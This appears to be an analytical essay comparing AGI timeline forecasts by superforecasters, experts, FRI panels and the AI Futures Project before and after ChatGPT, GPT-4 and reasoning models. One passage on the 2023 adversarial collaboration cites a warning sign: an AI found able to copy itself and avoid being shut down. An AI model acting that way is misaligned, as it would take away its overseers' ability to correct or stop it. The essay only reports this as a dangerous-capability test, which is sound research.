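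80,000 Hours quotes the tournament's superforecasters as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. This is an earlier point on the same curve as their median of 2060, though it sounds more optimistic. 80,000 Hours also treats the tournament's question as using the same definition as Metaculus's. According to Hadshar, the tournament's test included only some of the conditions in Metaculus's stricter AGI question, so it was easier to meet.

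Participants' written reasons show that language models were part of the debate before ChatGPT. One team cited "the impressive state of the art in language models" in arguing that AGI would arrive soon. Others argued that AI might keep improving predictably as developers used more computing power and data, or that a war could set off an AI arms race. Some also pointed out that other people's forecasts had recently moved earlier.

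Forecasters with later dates answered that this gave too much weight to the last few years. They doubted that the predictable improvement would continue, and if it stopped, AGI would need new breakthroughs. ChatGPT didn't settle the dispute, because it made existing progress visible to many more people. A sceptic who already thought language models were impressive could reasonably have kept the same date.

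This tournament's superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100, and seven months later Good Judgment's gave AGI a 60% chance by the same year. The lower figure doesn't show that superforecasters became more sceptical after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, because the panels and the definitions of AGI differed. A machine could convince Bostrom long before it met Good Judgment's definition, which required it to do everyone's job for $25 an hour.

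The tournament's later record also gives little reason to prefer 2060 to 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

### One question asked twice

FRI surveyed the tournament's participants after it ended, between November 2022 and February 2023. Most of the questions about AI had new definitions, but one was unchanged: whether, by 2100, the world economy's real output would ever exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Growth above 15% a year is one common test for transformative AI.

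| Group | Tournament, closed October 2022 | Survey, November 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The tournament column includes only people who later responded to the survey. The median for all superforecasters in the tournament was also 2.75%. The median for all experts in the tournament was 19%, slightly higher than in the column.

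The superforecasters' median rose by a quarter of a percentage point, which raised the odds by about 9%. At least 44 of the 78 survey respondents hadn't forecast growth in the tournament, so the two medians don't come from the same people. Tournament participants also had months of discussion and a reward for accuracy, while survey respondents worked alone and FRI offered them no reward. Some may have answered the survey before ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and all of them answered before GPT-4 did.

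The AI experts' median probability of explosive growth fell from 25% to 5%, but five experts answered the first time and 23 the second. That change of sample is a much simpler explanation for the drop than that ChatGPT persuaded them explosive growth was less likely.

Some of the answers also look careless. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% for the same growth happening by 2070, higher than their 3% for 2100. Growth by 2070 is also growth by 2100, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves. The 0.8-point gap is about three times the change we're trying to explain.

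The result is still some evidence against a dramatic revision. If the superforecasters had generally tripled their odds of explosive growth after ChatGPT, their median should have risen from 2.75% to about 8%, unless the new respondents and the missing reward lowered it by almost exactly as much. That is possible, but it seems more likely that most of them didn't change their forecasts much.

That evidence is about growth, though, and someone could move their AGI date earlier without expecting growth of 15% a year. For example, a superforecaster who tried ChatGPT might have moved their date for advanced AI from 2060 to 2045 but kept their answer to the growth question at 3%, because they thought slow adoption, regulation or a shortage of energy would hold back the economy in either case.

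### Eight weeks of argument after GPT-4

FRI had hoped that the tournament would bring superforecasters and experts closer together, but they remained far apart on AI risk. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions might not have been enough to absorb them.

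A smaller project, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had already tested something close to that explanation. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom FRI found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community.

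The two groups read background material, held video calls and argued online for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is less likely to explain their disagreement.

Even so, they ended almost as far apart as they had started. The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

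Six concerned participants lowered their risk forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. This is unusually direct evidence that an AI release changed forecasts, but it doesn't show whether participants changed their AGI dates. Someone could have moved their AGI date earlier because of GPT-4 and still become less worried because governments seemed to be taking AI risk more seriously.

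We can't learn from the project how GPT-4 first affected anyone's dates, because the project began after the model's release. Even the first forecasts came from people who had seen GPT-4 or read about it.

The answers Rosenberg and colleagues received about timing depended heavily on how they worded the question. They defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. So when surveyed, most superforecasters in the sceptical group accepted that very capable AI was likely this century.

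The sceptics' 90% for powerful AI is much higher than the 60% that Good Judgment's panel gave AGI by 2100 in the same spring, but again the groups and definitions differed. The definition of powerful AI required only mental abilities, and only in most domains. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Those tasks would delay AGI as the Future Fund defined it without delaying powerful AI.

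The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The question covers much more than the speed of AI progress, so the 405-year gap may also reflect other disagreements. Commenting on Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues' summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether the question included futures in which people follow the advice of AI systems that truly serve them, or gradually turn themselves into AIs. The summary lists the long gap between the sceptics' dates for powerful AI and for AI taking over as a topic for further research.

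Each date is one group's median, with no earlier answer to compare it with, so the dates can't show whether eight weeks of debate changed anyone's mind about timing. The risk forecasts suggest that views on timing didn't change much. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the groups' main disagreements was over how long AI would take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains. If the debate had brought their views on this much closer, their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 should also have converged, unless another disagreement grew at the same time.

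Both groups also said which events by 2030 would change their minds about the risk. One of the best shared tests was whether METR, which checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities didn't seem to be an important test for either side. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger, but they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

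Even a strong warning sign would leave a sceptic's forecast low. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. That person's forecast would rise to about 3.4% if the sign appeared and fall to about 0.4% if it didn't.

For both groups, whether their own peers changed their minds was a highly informative sign. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this probably reflected more than a wish to conform. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their forecasts, they have probably learned something important. A new AI model could therefore affect some forecasters only months after its release, once people they trusted had changed their minds.

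## Superforecasters surveyed after the arrival of reasoning models

After May 2023, no superforecaster panel appears to have published another AGI date until spring 2026. By then, OpenAI had released o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5.

In the meantime, only old superforecaster estimates were available. Benjamin Todd wrote in a comment on his 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* that he put little weight on them because they dated from 2022, before ChatGPT and reasoning models. Good Judgment's panel had answered later than that, but still 16 months before o1-preview.

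No panel seems to have collected AGI dates shortly before and shortly after o1 or o3 came out, so the 2026 answers can't show which release led superforecasters to revise their dates. A superforecaster who said 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2026 might have changed their mind after GPT-4, after o3, or gradually.

### One question repeated after nine months

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. FRI invited 67 superforecasters from Good Judgment Inc.'s list and recruited the experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. Panellists earn more for accurate forecasts on questions that resolve soon enough to score. Murphy and colleagues report that the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about twice as long as the median expert.

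In the first survey, in summer 2025, FRI asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (century), agriculture at level 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (epoch). Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

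The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of matched respondents, 264 of whom were experts or superforecasters.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
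| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered both times, so turnover can't explain these changes, as it could for Good Judgment's panel. A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to every superforecaster moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "decade" to "century". The largest group of superforecasters considered "decade" most likely in 2025 (38%) and "century" most likely in 2026 (43%). Among experts, the share who considered "century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

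Many individual forecasts changed substantially in ways the averages don't show. 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of that may be noise, since it's hard to judge consistently whether AI's impact will be closer to that of credit cards or electricity. The superforecasters' average also comes from at most 67 people.

Panellists may have influenced each other too. FRI publishes each survey's results, so superforecasters could see that the experts had given higher answers in 2025. By 2026 the gap between the two groups had shrunk from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters may have responded more strongly to new AI systems, or they may have given some weight to the experts' opinion.

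In either case, the change is weak evidence of how o1 or o3 affected forecasts, because both were out before the first survey and panellists already knew about reasoning models when they gave their 2025 answers. The change reflects what they learned over the next nine months, and FRI's summary doesn't attribute it to any particular release.

Panellists forecast how much AI will have changed society by a fixed year, 2040, so a change in their answers isn't a change in an AGI date. Someone could raise their answer because companies were adopting existing AI faster than expected, and still think AGI was as far off as before.

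### The AGI question of spring 2026

In the same 2026 survey, FRI asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they do. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

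The definition doesn't require robots, but a single occupation that AI hasn't mastered would delay AGI. The limit on cost is fairly loose. If a lawyer costs $60 an hour, an AI that does the same work for $300 still counts, although few firms would replace the lawyer with it. The Future Fund's definition, which Samotsvety used in 2022, had a limit of $25 an hour.

In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the test differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks allows for whole occupations that AI can't do. The footnote is probably a loose summary, since FRI presents the longer definition with the results.

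Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% for both superforecasters and experts. Assuming it does happen, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, with experts giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To turn the experts' conditional forecast into an ordinary one, we multiply each probability by 80%.

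| Year | Experts' probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The ordinary median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%, which requires a conditional probability of 50/80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is therefore about seven years too early. FRI's summary gives no similar range for superforecasters, but if theirs is as wide as the experts', their ordinary median is about 2054.

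These conversions treat each group as one person, which can be misleading. Suppose one member of a three-person panel gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2035, another says 80% and 2060, and the third says 50% and 2050. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the experts', so the calculation above would again give about 2057. But the members' ordinary medians are about 2037, 2067 and 2099, and the middle one is 2067. FRI could avoid this by converting each panellist's answers before taking the median.

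In the table, experts in 2026 gave AI an average 70% chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2040, but AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Their forecasts imply that if AI became that important by 2040, it would probably do so without AGI as FRI defined it.

### A date that depends on the panel's verdict

FRI asked when a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists, which may differ from when each forecaster expects it to exist. A panellist who expects AGI in 2044 but thinks the others will take three years to accept it should answer 2047. One who thinks the others would accept a less capable system as AGI should give a date earlier than their own.

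In LEAP's first survey, FRI had asked a similar question: what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%, which FRI at first reported as their probability that progress would be rapid. In the EA Forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected that the 23% was a share of votes rather than a probability, and that it was a prediction about the panel rather than about AI. FRI corrected the wording.

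Even a question about the majority's verdict can give a very different number from a direct one. In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it by mistake 20% of the time if it doesn't. Their probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

FRI argued in its defence that forecasters need questions that can be scored, and people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the other panellists will say. This is a reasonable case for including such questions, but titotal also wanted FRI to ask panellists directly what they believed, partly because people misread the indirect version, as David Mathers,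 a superforecaster who answered it, admitted he had.

The AGI question is simpler because forecasters estimate the chance of a majority rather than a share of votes. Still, the scoring argument is weaker for a date in the 2040s. Murphy and colleagues committed to at least three years of surveys, and the panel would have to run much longer than that before such a forecast could be scored.

### Why superforecasters no longer have the later date

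In FRI's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts'.

| Group | 2022 tournament | 2026, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2026, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2047 | about 2054 |
| Experts | 2046 | 2050 | about 2057 |

The converted dates are better for comparison with the 2022 forecasts, because the tournament's forecasters didn't have to assume advanced AI would arrive this century. Their 90% interval ran to 2120.

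After conversion, the experts' date is now 11 years later than it was in 2022, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that superforecasters revised their dates faster than experts did. Experts are unlikely to have concluded from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3 that AGI was further away. Something other than AI progress must have changed their date, and there are two good candidates.

One difference between the tournament and the 2026 survey is how they defined AGI. The tournament's test combined a long adversarial conversation, general knowledge, programming problems and an Atari game. The 2026 definition requires outperforming strong professionals in every office occupation, which sounds harder, and it also limits cost. This should push forecasters' dates later, although someone who thought nobody would bother to train one system for both conversation and Atari might expect the tournament's test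 to be passed later.

The tournament and LEAP also differ in their choice of experts. Only 23 or 24 experts gave a date in the tournament, including nine AI specialists, and all of them had signed up for four months of discussion about threats to humanity. People who do that may well expect AGI sooner than their colleagues. LEAP has hundreds of experts, whom FRI selected because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Many are economists or policy researchers.

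How much the superforecasters revised their date depends on which explanation is right. If the new panel of experts explains the whole 11-year difference in the experts' dates and the wording had no effect, superforecasters moved six years earlier, from 2060 to about 2054. If the wording explains all of it and affected both groups equally, the superforecasters of 2022 would have answered about 2071 to the new question, and their date has moved 17 years. If experts had also come to expect AGI sooner, the wording must have added more than 11 years, and the superforecasters' revision would be larger still.

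The two groups of superforecasters also differ, but both came mainly from the same pool of people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting, so their dates are somewhat easier to compare than the experts'. The later group gave an earlier year on what looks like a harder test. This is decent evidence that superforecasters expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, though how much sooner is very uncertain.

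Superforecasters were also the more sceptical group in early 2023, on a definition much closer to LEAP's. In the survey after the tournament, they gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply, or have an equally profound effect. The experts' median was 25%, Hadshar reports.

But the 2026 order is weak evidence that superforecasters now expect AGI before experts do, because a three-year difference is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 2039 and 2065. It would be safer to say that the gap between the groups has disappeared. Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts for a milestone in AI's ability to complete long software tasks, but they still expected AI to be slightly less important by 2040 than experts did.

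Much of the gap had probably closed by the time LEAP began. In the first three surveys of 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. It is unclear whether superforecasters had caught up by then or LEAP had recruited more cautious experts.

A bigger revision isn't necessarily a sign of better judgement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. If so, they had more to correct, which could explain why they moved about twice as far as experts on the importance scale, even if both groups were equally willing to learn.

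### Good Judgment's objection to "bullish"

Good Judgment has complained about how FRI described superforecasters' answers to a survey that FRI published in February 2026. The survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. FRI's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

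Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that, in their written reasons, many superforecasters who expected an early win for AI also thought it wouldn't mean much. The human score on ForecastBench dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement does. New systems also take the test every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck.

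Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in playing down a victory for AI. But its point about the written reasons is fair, and FRI raised some of the same doubts in its full report. Good Judgment doesn't mention AGI in its complaint, and a test that covers every office occupation is much harder to pass for a trivial reason. Still, the complaint shows that superforecasters can give an early date for a milestone without being especially impressed by AI.

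### What forecasters said would change their minds

LEAP's panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and people with similar numbers often have different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from LEAP's fourth survey. Some forecasters saw the high value of AI companies and the rush to build data centres as signs of a bubble. Others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenues greatly without their workforces growing. The two groups would presumably interpret a collapse in AI investment differently.

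In a pilot survey from August 2025, METR and FRI asked 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with experience in AI forecasting or technical AI research whether AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. They also asked how the answers would change if AI systems reached certain levels of ability at AI research. They didn't ask for an AGI date.

METR measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods used. Effective compute goes up fourfold if a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one and its methods need half as much for the same performance. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

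| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of about 2.5 while the experts' hardly changed, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. There were so few participants that one or two people could have changed either median, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

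Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario at this point". Another thought developers would end up training their models for the test, so a high score wouldn't carry over to other work. A third doubted that RE-Bench captured the novelty and open-ended planning that research requires.

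These answers are a reason to doubt that exam and benchmark scores alone would have changed superforecasters' AGI dates much when o1 and o3 came out. But a good score is strong evidence only if it's surprising, and superforecasters may have found o1's mathematics score more surprising in September 2024 than they would have a year later, though nobody asked them at the time.

Other people's testimony would sway some superforecasters less than it would sway the experts. The experts in the pilot thought faster progress would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

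The two groups disagreed most about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups' forecasts rose when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, but a gap remained.

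According to METR, the experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were divided about whether the acceleration would imply AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because of physical and technical barriers and because people would intervene. A superforecaster with these views could expect AGI capable of office work in the 2040s and still expect the economy to be transformed decades later.

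## Forecasts built on explicit models: the AI Futures Project

Unlike the superforecaster panels, which published only dates and some written reasons, the AI Futures Project publishes the calculation behind its forecasts, including the code. Readers can change one input and see how far the date moves. This often lets us tell how much of a revision came from new AI systems and how much from corrections to the forecasting model.

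In April 2025 the project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and then speeds up AI research. Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, wrote the supporting forecast with Nikola Jurkovic, a part-time intern at METR, and with the forecasting firm FutureSearch.

*Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) lists four FutureSearch forecasters: Tom Liptay, the firm's director of forecasting; Finn Hambly, who has a background in theoretical physics; Sergio Abriola, a mathematician with a strong record on Metaculus; and Tolga Bilge, a superforecaster. The firm's published figure combines only three people's answers.

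They were all forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive inside a leading AI company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition leaves out choosing which experiments to run, so it is narrower than AGI.

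| Median for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

For their overall forecasts, the forecasters adjusted the models' results for anything they thought the models missed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo's overall median was 2028.

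### From a trend to a date

The time-horizon model extends a trend that METR measured. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% success rate. At that rate, the best public model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 15 minutes.

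The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold, the time horizon at which AI could do all of the company's coding.
2. Count the doublings from 15 minutes to that threshold, and multiply by the time each doubling takes.
3. Add about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released.
4. Shorten the result, because AI will increasingly speed up AI research along the way.

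For a steady trend, step 2 is

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon).

Lifland's median threshold was ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, which is about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Jurkovic's was about a month and a half, or 240 hours, which is 9.9 doublings. Lifland thought AI that could do real six-month projects would be enough, but he set the threshold far higher because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed weren't the best engineers at an AI company.

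METR had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5. Counting from March 2025, and leaving out steps 3 and 4, a steady trend reaches their thresholds on these dates:

| Doubling time | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | early 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 4.5 months | late 2028 | spring 2031 |
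| 7 months | start of 2031 | autumn 2034 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays Lifland's date by 16 months and Jurkovic's by 10. Halving the threshold brings either date forward by only one doubling time, but the threshold still matters a lot because nobody knows it to within a factor of two. Lifland's 80% range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years, which is about 14 doublings, or five years at his preferred pace.

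The table's dates for a 4.5-month doubling time are later than 2027, the year the model produced for both forecasters, partly because of step 4. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power. If AI doubles the speed at which methods improve, overall progress becomes 1.5 times faster, and a year's progress takes eight months. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make methods improve 8.5 times faster, with smaller speedups before then.

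The forecast dates also depend on whether the doublings speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. With that acceleration, Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 37 months instead of 73, and Jurkovic's 9.9 take 29 instead of 45. Their dates would then be only eight months apart, even though their thresholds differ by a factor of more than 80.

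### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch used the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which Lifland also trusted more. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for each skill that real work requires but the test doesn't. The forecasters estimated these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What AI must still learn to do | Lifland | FutureSearch |
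|---|---|---|
| Complete much longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handle large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests that check its answers | 6 | 18.3 |
| Manage several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialise in a company's own work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Become cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about long tasks and less optimistic about everything else. The medians sum to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, but these sums are only rough estimates of the total because the median of a total generally isn't the sum of the medians.

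In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz writes that the biggest disagreement was over the feedback used to train coding systems, which comes from automatic tests or human ratings. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz found it hard to imagine developers producing the training data, or checking the AI's work, in much less time than that. Lifland conceded part of this, saying he had repeatedly seen AI improve at easily checked tasks with less effect on real work than he expected.

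### The objection to an accelerating trend

In mid-2025 titotal, the computational physicist who also criticised LEAP's wording, published a long critique of the model. The main target was the accelerating trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches every threshold, however high, before the end of 2028, whatever its starting point. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and 2026 was still the most likely year for a superhuman coder, although the median was 2035. titotal argued that neither METR's data nor the reasons Lifland and Jurkovic had given supported this particular curve.

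Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that acceleration becomes more plausible at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Lifland's answer to the nanosecond objection, now included in his forecast with Jurkovic, is that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance that the trend is already accelerating. His May 2025 version made acceleration more likely as horizons grow and no longer fixed its rate at exactly 10%.

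They also acknowledged several smaller mistakes, paid titotal $500 for finding them, and defended the model as the least bad one available. They said that even without built-in acceleration, the model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

The project also argues that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, so the trend has to accelerate at some point. But METR measures how often a system succeeds, not whether it beats a person. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted that a system better than any human could still fail more often as tasks get longer, and so never reach an infinite horizon.

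I don't think the replies remove the main problem, which is that the forecast depends heavily on whether the trend is assumed to be steady, and the data can't yet settle that. Kokotajlo tested a steady trend in December 2025. With his other settings unchanged, the model's date for automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the date was 2030.

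### The longer forecasts of 2025

Lifland's May 2025 version moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. These changes came from corrections to the models, not from a new AI system. The largest correction, which added 13 months in the time-horizon model, was for diminishing returns, meaning that the same effort produces less progress as researchers use up the easy ideas.

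In December 2025 the project replaced both models with a new one. With Lifland's median settings, it gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The April time-horizon model had given January 2027 with an accelerating trend and September 2028 with a steady one, so the new date was about three to five years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Approximate delay |
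|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches superhuman coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this five-year shift clearly came from AI performing worse than predicted, with 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings implied. The slower growth in computing power and staff may also partly reflect new information. Even if that slower growth were entirely due to new information, changes to the model would still account for most of the shift, as the project said at the time.

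One of those changes fixed a bug that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated had made the model's median about nine months too early. In their example, methods should have been improving 1.87 times faster than normal at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Lifland had already put his overall median at 2030 in April because he suspected the model contained mistakes. By the end of the year, his median was 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029, both about two years later than before. The newer dates are for an "automated coder", a milestone reached when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone has a looser efficiency requirement than the original, so both revisions would probably have been somewhat larger on the original milestone.

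### Two forecasters' AGI dates since 2022

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) also reconstructs the project leaders' past medians for AGI. The project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older medians were for different milestones, such as AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs.

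| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his median 12 years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, a period that includes the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. He wrote that he had forgotten exactly why, but that the cause was probably faster progress than he expected, "e.g. GPT-4", and perhaps more thought about an update by Ajeya Cotra. Though his recollection is vague, he is one of the few elite forecasters who have linked a change in their AGI date to a particular release.

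He moved his median another three years earlier in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. He attributed this to early results from his own model and to RE-Bench scores that were better than he would have guessed. He didn't mention reasoning models, though they might have affected his date through those scores.

Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, a drop the project connects with his joining OpenAI. He then stayed at 2027 through GPT-4, o1-preview and the announcement of o3. Someone who already expects rapid progress has little reason to revise when it arrives. He moved to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him.

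### The dispute with the press

In January 2026 the project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other outlets had misreported the new model. Some had implied that the team was confident AGI would arrive in 2027, and some had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one. Several had presented the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings.

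The published numbers support the complaint. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050, which is too wide to show confidence in 2027. The most likely year can also be earlier than the median, because the chance of a late arrival is spread over many decades. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but comparing the new median with the scenario's 2027 makes the revision look like about three and a half. Lifland's median moved by three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035.

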